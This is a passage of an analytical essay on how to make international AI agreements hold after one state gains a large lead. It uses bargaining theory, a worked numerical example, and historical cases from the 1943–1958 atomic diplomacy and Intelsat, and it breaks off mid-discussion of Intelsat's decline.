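# Designing AI treaty commitments that survive a shift in relative power

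## Why a promise made between equals may fail once one side leads

States competing in artificial intelligence (AI) may still want agreements on how fast to develop the strongest systems, which military uses to rule out, who gets access, and how to divide the resulting wealth. Such agreements are easiest to reach while no state is clearly ahead, since each still has something to fear from the others. But if one signatory later pulls so far ahead that it no longer needs the rest, its reasons for signing may no longer hold, even though it is still formally bound.

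Researchers have proposed many ways to bind such a future leader in advance. Some would put development into a joint project or divide a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) among several holders. Others rely on chips that block forbidden uses, assets that a violator would lose, shares in future profits, or penalties that start automatically. Still others try to prevent either side from gaining a lead, or would have AI systems enforce the agreement. All of these proposals respond to what political scientists call the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. The theory grew out of the study of war, where its logic is easiest to see.

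### Why states that could bargain still fight

War harms everyone in it, including the winner, so some peaceful settlement should leave both sides better off. The central puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is why they fail to reach one when both know that fighting will harm them.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. Each would win a war with probability 0.5 and would lose 0.1 by fighting. Each therefore expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 0.4. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general form. If state A wins with probability p, and war destroys a fraction d of the prize, A expects p(1 − d) from fighting. State B can offer A that much and keep 1 − p(1 − d). This is d more than the (1 − p)(1 − d) that B would expect from fighting, so B gains everything the war would have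 destroyed. However strong A is, B does better to make this offer than to fight, provided that B knows how strong A is and that A keeps to the bargain.

Each proviso can fail, and Fearon builds a theory of war on the two failures. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about it. They may also be unable to commit themselves to a bargain that one of them would later want to break. (Fearon adds a weaker explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided. Powell argues that this too is a commitment problem underneath.)

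Courts solve most commitment problems inside a country. A firm that breaks a contract can expect a judgment against it, and the seizure of its property if it does not pay. States have no comparable authority above them. The International Court of Justice can rule against a government, but enforcement then passes to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, which Fearon defines as "the absence of an authority capable of policing agreements". He does not think anarchy explains much by itself. Two states can keep a bargain for a very long time without a court if it always suits both of them. The lack of a court matters when a bargain suits a state at signing but later stops suiting it.

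Preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be much weaker later, is the clearest case. Fearon points out that a rival's growth, the usual explanation, is not enough to cause war, because a rising state has every reason to avoid an attack while it is still weak and so should be willing to offer generous concessions both now and in the future. War can still occur because the rising state, though it can make concessions today, has no way to bind itself to keep making them once it is stronger.

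Powell finds the same mechanism in two other situations: when striking first brings a large advantage, and when states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power. His examples of the second are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. In every case, he writes, "large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power can lead to war". The second situation matters for AI agreements because many of the things states might trade (chips, model weights, access to research) are themselves sources of power. A concession meant to compensate a rival for falling behind could therefore put that rival ahead.

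Better information does not solve this problem, as Powell illustrates with Britain in the 1930s. The British government began the decade unsure of Hitler's aims and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As it grew more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, it fought. Inspections and monitoring help when states misjudge each other. But they could plausibly make an attack more likely if they only show a lagging party how fast its rival is pulling ahead, and nothing will hold the rival to its promises afterwards.

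### A worked example

Two states, A and B, share a prize worth 1 in every period. They can divide each period's prize peacefully in any way. Either can instead start a war, and the winner takes the whole prize in that period and every later one. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, once. Each side would win a war in the first period with probability 0.5, but from the next period on, A would win with probability 0.95. Both sides know all of this.

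Start with a single later period. If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning two periods' worth of prize:

- B fights now: 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.90.

If B waits, A can fight in the later period and expect 0.95 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.85, so A will accept no less than 0.85 of that period's prize. That leaves B at most 0.15. In the first period, the most A can hand over is the whole prize.

- B waits: at most 1 + 0.15 = 1.15.

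Peace is possible because 1.15 is more than 0.90. A does not need to offer nearly that much, because B will accept anything above 0.90.

Now add one more later period. An early war becomes more attractive to B, because the winner enjoys the prize for longer:

- B fights now: 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.40.

B's payoff from waiting hardly improves. At the start of the second period, A could fight for two periods of the prize and expect 0.95 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.80. That leaves B at most 0.20 of the total of 2.

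- B waits: at most 1 + 0.20 = 1.20.

So B fights, even if A offers it everything in the first period. Neither side has miscalculated, yet war leaves each with an expected 1.40, when an even split in all three periods would have given each 1.50. A would willingly promise that split, but B cannot rely on the promise, because from the second period on A gets 1.00 by keeping it and 1.80 by going to war.

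The longer the future in which the stronger side can enjoy its position, the worse this gets for B:

| Periods after the first | B expects from fighting now | Most B can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 2.90 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 5.40 | 1.60 |

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose there are still two later periods, but A's chance of winning rises in steps, from 0.5 to 0.725 and then to 0.95. In the second period A now expects 0.725 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.35 from war, which leaves up to 0.65 for B. With the whole first period added, B could get as much as 1.65 by waiting, well above the 1.40 it expects from fighting at once, so peace is possible again. Peace can also survive an abrupt shift if the shift is small enough. With two later periods, B has to fight only if A's chance jumps above 0.85.

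If the jump is to 0.95, keeping the peace requires A to guarantee B enough in later periods to match the 1.40 B expects from fighting. If they split the first period evenly, B receives 0.5 and needs another 0.90 over the two later periods, or 0.45 in each. A then keeps 0.55 in each, or 1.10 in all. A would expect 1.80 from breaking the guarantee and fighting, which is 0.70 more. B can therefore trust the guarantee only if A stands to lose more than 0.70 by breaking it, nearly two thirds of what A earns in those two periods by keeping it.

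Even 0.7 may understate A's gain from breaking the deal, because it assumes that A has to fight. By the second period B would expect 0.05 × 2 − 0.1 = 0 from a war, so B might give in to a demand for everything, and A's gain would then be 0.90. Early concessions reduce the gain. If A gives up the whole first period, B needs only 0.20 in each later one, A keeps 1.60, and the gain from breaking the deal by war falls to 0.20. This is one argument for signing early, while the future leader still has a reason to concede something.

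The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out allies, domestic politics and mistakes. In this model, a treaty that only records the 0.45 does not change the sums above. A commitment device has to take more than 0.7 away from A when A is by far the stronger party.

### Why AI could make the shift large and fast

National power usually shifts through economic growth and rearmament, over years or decades, which gives rivals time to adjust their bargains gradually. AI might shift it faster. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could reassure its rivals if it were about to obtain AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work. They see some chance that the United States gets there well before anyone else, partly because a small head start in building more capable systems could grow into a much larger one. The most obvious way this could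 happen is through AI that does AI research, since whoever has the best systems also has the best help in building the next ones.

A big enough lead in AI could then turn into other kinds of power. Patell and Guest list new offensive and defensive weapons, devastating cyberattacks and very well designed influence campaigns. Some writers go further, claiming that the only state with such systems could upset nuclear deterrence and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcome on all others and to keep doing so. In the worked example, this would be a jump from 0.5 to 0.95 or beyond, with many later periods in which to benefit from it. The size of the jump and the number of later periods both give B more reason to fight early.

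AI also weakens the ordinary reasons for keeping promises. States normally punish bad faith through reputation and repeated dealings, but a state far ahead of the rest may care little about either. Patell and Guest describe two difficulties. First, costs that look large today may look small after the shift. If AI brings enormous economic growth, a sum of money that would now ruin a government could become trivial to it. Second, leaders and their aims change. A rival may accept that the present American government means well and still doubt that its successors will, or that anyone's good intentions would survive gaining overwhelming power. Costly signals, meaning actions that a state with hostile plans would not find worth imitating, help with doubts about present motives but do much less to settle doubts about future ones.

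### Doubts that a decisive advantage is attainable

Patell and Guest themselves say it is far from clear that AI could deliver this kind of dominance. The main doubt concerns retaliation. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a leader would have to reduce the expected harm from the rival's response to below what the leader regards as disastrous, and a handful of surviving warheads could be enough to prevent this. Patell and Guest take their definition of decisive strategic advantage from Coates, who, they report, concludes that the technical conditions are so demanding that even sole possession of powerful AI would probably not meet them. They cite Mitre and colleagues, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani, for the same doubt.

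In the example, if B can still retaliate, a war lowers A's payoff by 1 instead of 0.1. In the second period A expects 0.95 × 2 − 1 = 0.90 from fighting, less than the 1.10 it gets by honouring the guarantee. A therefore keeps its word without any other commitment device, as long as it believes that B would strike back. Surviving nuclear forces are in effect an existing and very large penalty for breaking the guarantee.

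That is reassuring about national survival but much less so about most of what an AI treaty would contain. A leader could stop sharing profits, cut off access to its models or leave a joint project without threatening anyone's existence. A lagging party seems very unlikely to start a nuclear war over unpaid dividends. So the sceptics may well be right about decisive advantage, but a leader without it could still break the economic and technical parts of an agreement at little risk.

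A government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may consider preventive action, even if the advantage would never have materialised. Analysts disagree widely about how likely such action is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

Uncertainty should make a preventive attack less likely. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states. It may also expect to catch up later. To see roughly how much such doubts matter in the example, suppose B thinks that the jump to 0.95 will happen with probability q, and that otherwise the two sides stay even. In that second case, A expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.90 from a later war, which leaves up to 1.10 for B. The most B can get by waiting is then 1 + 0.20q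 + 1.10(1 − q), which falls below 1.40 only when q is above roughly 0.78. B can therefore still be persuaded to wait if it is 60 per cent sure of being overtaken.

Patell and Guest similarly conclude that credible restraint is difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will get there alone, and more feasible under realistic uncertainty. This is encouraging for preventing a war in the next few years, but less helpful for drafting commitments that are supposed to last. Once the shift happens, the uncertainty is gone, and any device that depended on it stops working. The right case to design for is the hard one, in which one state has pulled away and everybody knows it.

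### Where diplomacy stands

Washington and Beijing have not yet made a promise that would need such a device. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The AI measures they announced included no binding limit on what either side may build. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next exchange was due by November, but it is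 unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Neither the AsiaOne report nor the Chinese account by Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, mentions a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the session as set for that month. No report of it could be found by early December.

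### Five tests for a commitment device

In the worked example, the agreement holds only if the leader, when tempted to break it, expects to lose more than it would gain by doing so. Whether a given device can meet this condition depends mostly on the answers to five questions.

1. Who physically holds what the leader needs? If chips, machines or keys sit on the leader's territory, the leader can seize them, whatever the contract says about ownership. Assets abroad are safer from seizure, but they restrain the leader only while it still needs them.

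2. Does the device work without the leader's consent? A penalty is worth little if it requires a vote that the leader can veto, and so is an inspection if the leader can turn the inspectors away. The same goes for a chip restriction that depends on software updates from the leader's own companies.

3. What is the leader's breakout time, that is, how long would it need to rebuild or seize whatever the agreement withholds from it? Negotiators will have to estimate this at signing, with the technology of the day. A leader with far better AI may manage it much faster, so the original estimate could turn out to be badly optimistic.

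4. Does the forfeit, meaning what the leader loses by breaking the agreement, grow with the leader's gains? In the example a forfeit of 0.8 is enough while the prize is worth 1 per period. Let AI raise the prize to 10 per period after signing, with B still entitled to 45 per cent. A now gets 11 over the two later periods by honouring the deal and 0.95 × 20 − 0.1 = 18.9 by fighting. The temptation has grown from 0.7 to 7.9, and a forfeit fixed at 0.8 no longer deters anybody.

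5. Would others see a violation in time to act? The lagging parties have to notice it, agree on what they saw and respond, all within the leader's breakout time. Suppose the leader needs six months to replace what the others withhold. Inspectors who take four months to confirm a breach leave two months for everything else, including the argument among the remaining parties about who should bear the cost of responding.

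## Atomic agreements before and after the American lead, 1943 to 1958

In 1943 Britain and the United States agreed to build the atomic bomb together. Two years later power had shifted, because the United States had the bomb and Britain did not. The British spent the next thirteen years trying to recover the partnership they thought they had secured. In 1946, American officials also drew up a plan to put atomic energy under an international authority, designed so that no country would gain much by breaking the rules. The plan never came into force, but the officials who wrote it had thought harder than most about how to make states keep their commitments.

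### The Quebec Agreement

Britain began the first concerted atomic bomb programme but ran short of resources. It eventually paused the work and moved its expertise into the Manhattan Project, the American programme, as a junior partner (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Once its scientists had shared what they knew with the Americans, Britain could not take that contribution back.

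President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed the terms of atomic cooperation at Quebec on 19 August 1943. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). Neither would pass information to third parties unless both agreed. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would set the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. Scientists in the two countries working on the same problems would exchange information fully.

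The United States had the stronger position in the Quebec Agreement because it was already paying far more of the cost, and two of the terms reflect this. The agreement promised full exchange of information in general, but left information about designing and running large plants, which a country would need to make its own bombs, to ad hoc arrangements. Churchill also gave up any claim to post-war industrial benefits beyond what the American president considered "fair and just", so the text itself made Britain's commercial share depend on the goodwill of the country that would later lead.

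The Quebec text also left open what would happen after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill addressed this in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, in an aide-mémoire (a short written record of a conversation). They agreed to continue full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", in the words of Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944); "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project. The commitment looked strong because neither side could leave alone, but it carried no penalty. Hardly anyone except the two leaders knew about it, and within a year Roosevelt was dead and Churchill was out of office.

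The consent clause operated once, in July 1945, when the British members of the Combined Policy Committee agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. This is little evidence of how well the clause could restrain anyone, because Britain also wanted the war over and had no reason to refuse.

### How the sharing stopped

In November 1945 the new leaders, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with the Canadian prime minister calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. They soon disagreed about what it meant. R. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic affairs, later traced the quarrel in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, which this account follows.

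Britain announced that it would build large reactors to produce plutonium and asked the United States for help. American officials doubted that it was wise to help build them in a country so exposed in any future war. They also pointed out that Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties, so a revised atomic agreement might have to become public. They feared that publication would upset the talks on international control about to begin at the UN. The British replied that cooperation was neither full nor effective.

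Attlee then raised the matter with Truman. He argued that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and was now entitled to information that would help it restart. He complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, where they gained, but much less where Britain would benefit. Truman answered that the words "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science. He said nobody had told him that they meant designs for plutonium plants, and he had not signed on that understanding.

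In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which tightly limited the sharing of atomic information with any foreign country, including allies. The United States had already interpreted its wartime promise to share narrowly, and the act made a broader interpretation illegal. Most of the promised sharing had therefore ended within a year of Hiroshima, although Washington had never announced that it was leaving the wartime agreements.

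### What Britain could still bargain with

Britain did have a claim to uranium ore that the Americans wanted. The richest ore came from the Belgian Congo, and since 1944 a joint body, the Combined Development Trust, had been buying it for both countries. During the war all the ore went to the United States. In July 1946, a month before the McMahon Act, the two governments agreed to split new supplies equally. Britain had no large reactors running yet, so its half piled up while the American plants ran short.

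By late 1947 the British stockpile had reached about 3,200 tons. The Americans put their own needs at 2,547 tons a year, so the British stockpile would have covered roughly fifteen months of American needs. An official of the US Atomic Energy Commission told senators that some of its operations would have had to close without a better allocation.

American records from that winter show how seriously Washington took this. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett warns his colleagues that no British government could be expected to sell its uranium for dollars, because the money would do little to ease Britain's financial crisis and the uranium was worth far more to the government politically and militarily. Another official, Edmund Gullion, objected that the negotiating draft gave the British no particular incentive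 to part with their stock. With ore at stake, even the McMahon Act began to look less rigid. Acheson (1947) told the American ambassador in Belgium that the State Department was studying whether the Act would let it trade information for continued supplies. The British had argued for more than a year that signed promises entitled them to information, with much less success.

But Britain needed American money. The Marshall Plan, the programme of aid for European recovery, was before Congress, and two senior Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, knew by then about the consent clause. *Memorandum of Conversation*, a record by the secretary of defense, Forrestal, of their meeting with Lovett, lists the American aims as, first, scrapping the clause and, second, getting most of the British stockpile across the Atlantic. Vandenberg added that if the talks failed he would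 feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain. The State Department did not want to make aid conditional on uranium, because it thought Europeans would react badly. Even so, Lovett (1947) asked the American embassy in London to tell the British foreign secretary that the talks had moved forward because members of Congress were worried about uranium in connection with the aid programme.

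The result was the modus vivendi of 7 January 1948, an informal arrangement recorded in the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee. It cancelled the consent clause along with most of the other wartime agreements. All Congolese ore for 1948 and 1949 would go to the United States, which could also draw on the stockpile in Britain if it ran short. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, given to a congressional committee two weeks later, Lovett (1948) said that the British had arrived with orders not to ship a single pound. By his account, they changed their minds after the Americans made clear that no part of the Western world could feel secure if bomb production suffered.

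In return, Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as each country's law allowed. Lovett described these terms as "heavily loaded in our favor". A few years later, Arneson conceded that the United States had been more restrictive in practice than Britain would have liked. He blamed the McMahon Act, which limited the exchange and which only the United States could change.

The ore gave Britain one more chance to bargain. The allocation ran out at the end of 1949, and the State Department's *A Program for Tripartite Negotiations* (1949) gave this as a reason to start new talks promptly. According to United Press's *Partnership In Atomic Weapons*, by December the negotiators had a draft under which the three countries would share research secrets but only the United States would make bombs. The report said the deal would benefit Washington by removing a threat to its foreign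 ore supply, since Britain had a claim to half the output of the Congolese and Canadian mines. It added that Britain had never used this claim, which is hard to reconcile with the equal split of 1946. The talks collapsed after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme who had spied for the Soviet Union, was arrested in February 1950.

### Why cooperation came back in 1958

Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In July 1958 Congress amended the atomic energy law to let the United States share weapons information with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Britain was the only ally that clearly qualified. The two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement the day after the amendment became law and exchanged weapon designs under it.

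One reason is that the United States had much less left to protect. A law meant to stop other countries from learning how to build a bomb achieved little against Britain, which had already built several kinds and now had results of its own to trade. The other reason is that the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The launch shook American confidence in the country's technical lead and made an ally's laboratories more attractive. The two effects are hard to separate because Sputnik and Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test came about a month apart. The partnership returned when the American lead over Britain had narrowed and the United States again saw some use for a partner, not because of the old promises.

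### Did the ore outlast the paper?

Part of the record suggests that Britain's written rights failed while its physical assets kept their value. The promise to share information had almost no force by August 1946, while the equal split of ore lasted until January 1948. When the Americans ended the wartime agreements, they kept the joint body for buying ore because they still needed it.

But the consent clause formally lasted until the same deal that ended the equal split of the ore. American officials did not treat it as worthless, either. Lovett was especially keen to be rid of provisions that "appeared to bind this country to consult" Britain before using the bomb, and a clause with no force would not have been worth the effort to remove. It probably had some nuisance value, since ignoring it openly would have embarrassed the United States with a close ally.

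Britain's ore supply was also less secure than it looks. Britain did not own the Congolese mines, so its half of future output was another right on paper, which depended on agreements with Belgium and the United States. Britain physically held only the stockpile on its own soil, which the Americans had to ask for and the British cabinet at first refused to ship.

Holding the ore gave Britain only limited leverage, because Britain relied on the United States for economic aid and for protection against the Soviet Union, and each dependence was larger than the American need for ore. That need was also temporary. Lovett told Congress that he wanted secure supplies at least until new methods reduced the dependence on imports, and new mines would have the same effect. On the five tests, the stockpile did well on physical possession but badly on breakout time, since it could delay the United States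 by a year or two at most. It seems fair to credit the ore with bringing the Americans back to negotiations and winning a narrow exchange of information, but it could not restore the original bargain.

Secrecy, rather than the shift in power, may explain why the commitment failed. Roosevelt never submitted the Quebec Agreement to the Senate, and Congress wrote the McMahon Act, which broke the agreement, without knowing about it. Senator McMahon reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that the Act would not have passed if Congress had seen the agreement. Roosevelt's copy of the Hyde Park aide-mémoire went missing in the files after his death, apparently because a clerk thought "Tube Alloys" had something to do with ships. Lovett, speaking to Congress, called the wartime deals "mysterious under-cover arrangements of no definable status".

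This explains the wording of the 1946 Act well, but not what happened next. When Vandenberg and Hickenlooper found out about the consent clause, they wanted to remove it rather than find a way for the United States to honour it, and one of them was ready to use aid to Britain as leverage. Openness might have produced a milder law in 1946, or it might equally have produced an earlier fight over the clause. The two governments did not learn the lesson about ratification either. Lovett recommended the modus vivendi to Congress partly because his lawyers thought it did not need the Senate's approval, and the British government had still not published it in April 1954 (Hansard, 1954).

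There was also real fear of spies. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and in March the British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the wartime project there. Congress might have tightened the rules after that even if Britain had been level with the United States. Truman's reading of the texts also had some basis. The Quebec promises on sharing information were about finishing a wartime project, and the project was finished. The Hyde Park text is much harder to read that way.

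All of these explanations are compatible with the commitment problem. Most agreements have ambiguous wording and missing paperwork, and partners who need each other usually work around these problems. After 1945 the United States could settle each doubtful point in its own favour and lose little by doing so.

### A plan to make seizure pointless

While American officials were telling the British that closer cooperation might spoil the UN talks, the State Department was preparing a much more radical offer for those talks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the offer in March 1946. It is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who headed the supervising committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants who wrote it.

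The consultants began by rejecting a treaty in which countries would run their own atomic industries, promise not to make bombs, and admit inspectors. Mines and reactors can serve both peaceful and military purposes, so inspectors would have to judge what the owners intended. The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run everything dangerous, from the uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. Any national uranium mine would then be a violation, whatever its purpose, and an illegal mine is far easier to spot than the misuse of a legal one.

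The Authority's plants could still be seized, since they had to stand on some country's territory and the consultants did not think a UN guard could hold one against the host country's army. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others could take over the ones on theirs and would be no worse off. The seizure would also be an unmistakable warning. The consultants estimated that a country would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence the outcome of a war. To lengthen this time, they wanted stocks kept small and, where practicable, material treated to make it unsuitable for bombs.

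The consultants tried to reduce the gain from breaking the agreement, so that even a weak penalty might be enough to prevent it. The guarantee in the earlier worked example relied on the penalty alone, and held only if the leader stood to lose more than 0.70 by breaking it. Proposals to place AI data centres in several countries borrow the consultants' idea.

Countries with equal plants may not build weapons equally fast, though. Country A might need nine months to turn seized plants into weapons, because its engineers have done it before, while country B needs eighteen. If B seizes its own plants one month after A does, A has bombs ten months before B. In 1946 the United States had the experienced engineers. The consultants considered this practical knowledge a large part of the American lead and expected it to take years to fade.

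### The order of the steps

The balance would exist only once the plan was complete. Until then, the United States would give up its monopoly in stages, and their order would determine who carried the risk. The consultants insisted only that the Authority first get control of raw materials everywhere, because nothing else would work without it. The United States could transfer its plants and bombs later, on a schedule to be negotiated, and need not stop making bombs when the Authority opened. It would also release information in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

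Barnard and colleagues told their American readers that if the plan collapsed partway, the United States would still have its plants and would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This was meant to reassure Congress, but Soviet readers must have seen it as the danger. The Soviet Union would open its territory to foreign geologists and hand over its uranium early on, and would then have to trust the United States to complete the later stages. Nothing in the plan would leave the United States worse off for stopping halfway.

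Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the American proposal, kept the Authority and the wide distribution of its plants but changed the enforcement. The original report relied on transparency and cooperation more than on immediate punishment, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory account. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". In his speech of 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he listed offences, including seizure of the Authority's plants, that should carry fixed penalties. He added that no country should be able to use its UN Security Council veto to protect itself. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that a long debate would use up the warning time. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after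 the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

Baruch's change would have let a penalty go ahead without the violator's consent, as the five tests require. But it would also have taken a written right away from the weaker party without putting a matching restraint on the stronger one. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the UN, and the veto was one of its few protections. The United States would have been the only country with atomic bombs until the last stages, and it is difficult to see who would have punished it, even without the veto.

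Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order, with a ban on atomic weapons first and control second. Under his draft convention, countries would destroy all finished and unfinished weapons within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). Only the United States had any, so it would give up its advantage at once and then have to trust the Soviet Union to accept inspection later. The American plan had likewise required the Soviet Union to take the first serious risk.

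The Soviet position moved a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from Stalin's papers. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned the leadership that it looked weak because it appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested offering permanent international inspection, and Stalin approved. But the inspectors would work within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could block them in the Council.

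A better sequence probably would not have saved the talks. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his weapons either. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, the American government feared Soviet troops in Europe while its own forces were going home, and would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls. The State Department's *United States Views on the United Kingdom Aide-Mémoire* (1948) attributed the deadlock to Soviet behaviour in general and only partly to atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, and find that by mid-1946 the American administration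 had given up whatever hope it had.

Nobody has tested whether dispersed plants would have restrained a leading country. The consultants expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after they wrote.

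## Intelsat and proposals for a joint AGI project

The United States did put a strategic technology under joint ownership in 1964, eighteen years after the atomic talks, when Intelsat was founded. Intelsat owned the satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents, and its members shared the costs, votes and returns. American commitment weakened over the following decades, so Intelsat's history shows how a leading member behaved once a joint project suited it less. Intelsat is also the model for an unusually detailed plan to build advanced AI jointly.

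### Votes in proportion to investment

The United States could have built a satellite system alone. It had a large technical lead, and Congress had created a private company, Comsat, in 1962 to run the American side. Comsat ordered the first satellite before other countries had signed any agreement. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI, the US government wanted partners for political reasons. It wanted to score a quick success against the Soviet Union in space, gain influence in developing countries, and prevent an AT&T monopoly that would have served mostly rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology.

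The founders signed an interim agreement in August 1964. It gave each member ownership and votes in proportion to its share of the costs (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). The United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Comsat also managed the system.

The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets and large contracts, needed the American votes plus at least 12.5 points from other members. Since the others held 39 points, they needed more than 26.5 to block such a decision. The European members had 30.5, enough to block one if they stayed united. But for some decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, the points needed from other members fell to 8.5 after sixty days of deadlock.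 Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so the United States could then go ahead with their support alone. New members reduced the existing members' shares, but a 17 per cent limit on the newcomers' combined share kept the American share just above half.

In return for this control, the United States promised to renegotiate within a few years. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted poor terms in the hope of better ones later. The Americans cared most about the early choices, such as the type of satellite, and were willing to have less influence afterwards.

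The definitive agreement, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), came into force in February 1973. It tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites and capped its vote on the board at 40 per cent. A substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors. With 40 per cent, the United States could block a proposal under the first rule, but a nearly unanimous board could still pass it under the second. Comsat had also lost management of the system by 1979. According to Goodale's *The New Cable-TV Act*, its voting share had fallen to 24 per cent by the mid-1980s, still the largest on the board.

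The United States gave up formal control of Intelsat about three years later than the interim agreement had aimed for, but it gave up votes while its real advantage was also shrinking. Forethought accepts that a state whose lead in AI was growing might be less willing to do the same.

### How the single system ended

In the negotiations of 1964 and 1969–71, the United States wanted Intelsat to be the only international satellite system, while France and others wanted the freedom to run regional ones (Schwartz 1986, *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit*). Under the compromise, a member planning a separate international system first had to consult Intelsat's assembly, to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The assembly had six months to reply and could only make recommendations. Members could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, and the rules did not cover satellites used solely for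 national security.

The United States later used the freedom that the Europeans had insisted on. In March 1983, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received the first of several applications from American companies that wanted to compete with Intelsat. The 1962 act that created Comsat already permitted additional systems if the national interest required them (U.S. Code, 2004). In November 1984, President Reagan declared in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* (Reagan, 1984) that it did, and the FCC conditionally approved rival systems the following year.

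The government still gave Intelsat some protection. It promised to consult, and it barred the new systems from connecting to the public telephone network, which the FCC expected to protect Intelsat's core revenue. Officials estimated that this would shield 90 per cent of the revenue from direct competition, according to *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System* (Rein and Frank, 1989). But the FCC also decided that only a reasonable risk to Intelsat's existence would count as "significant economic harm". Later in the decade it dropped a rule that had required American carriers, mainly AT&T, to use one satellite circuit for every cable circuit.

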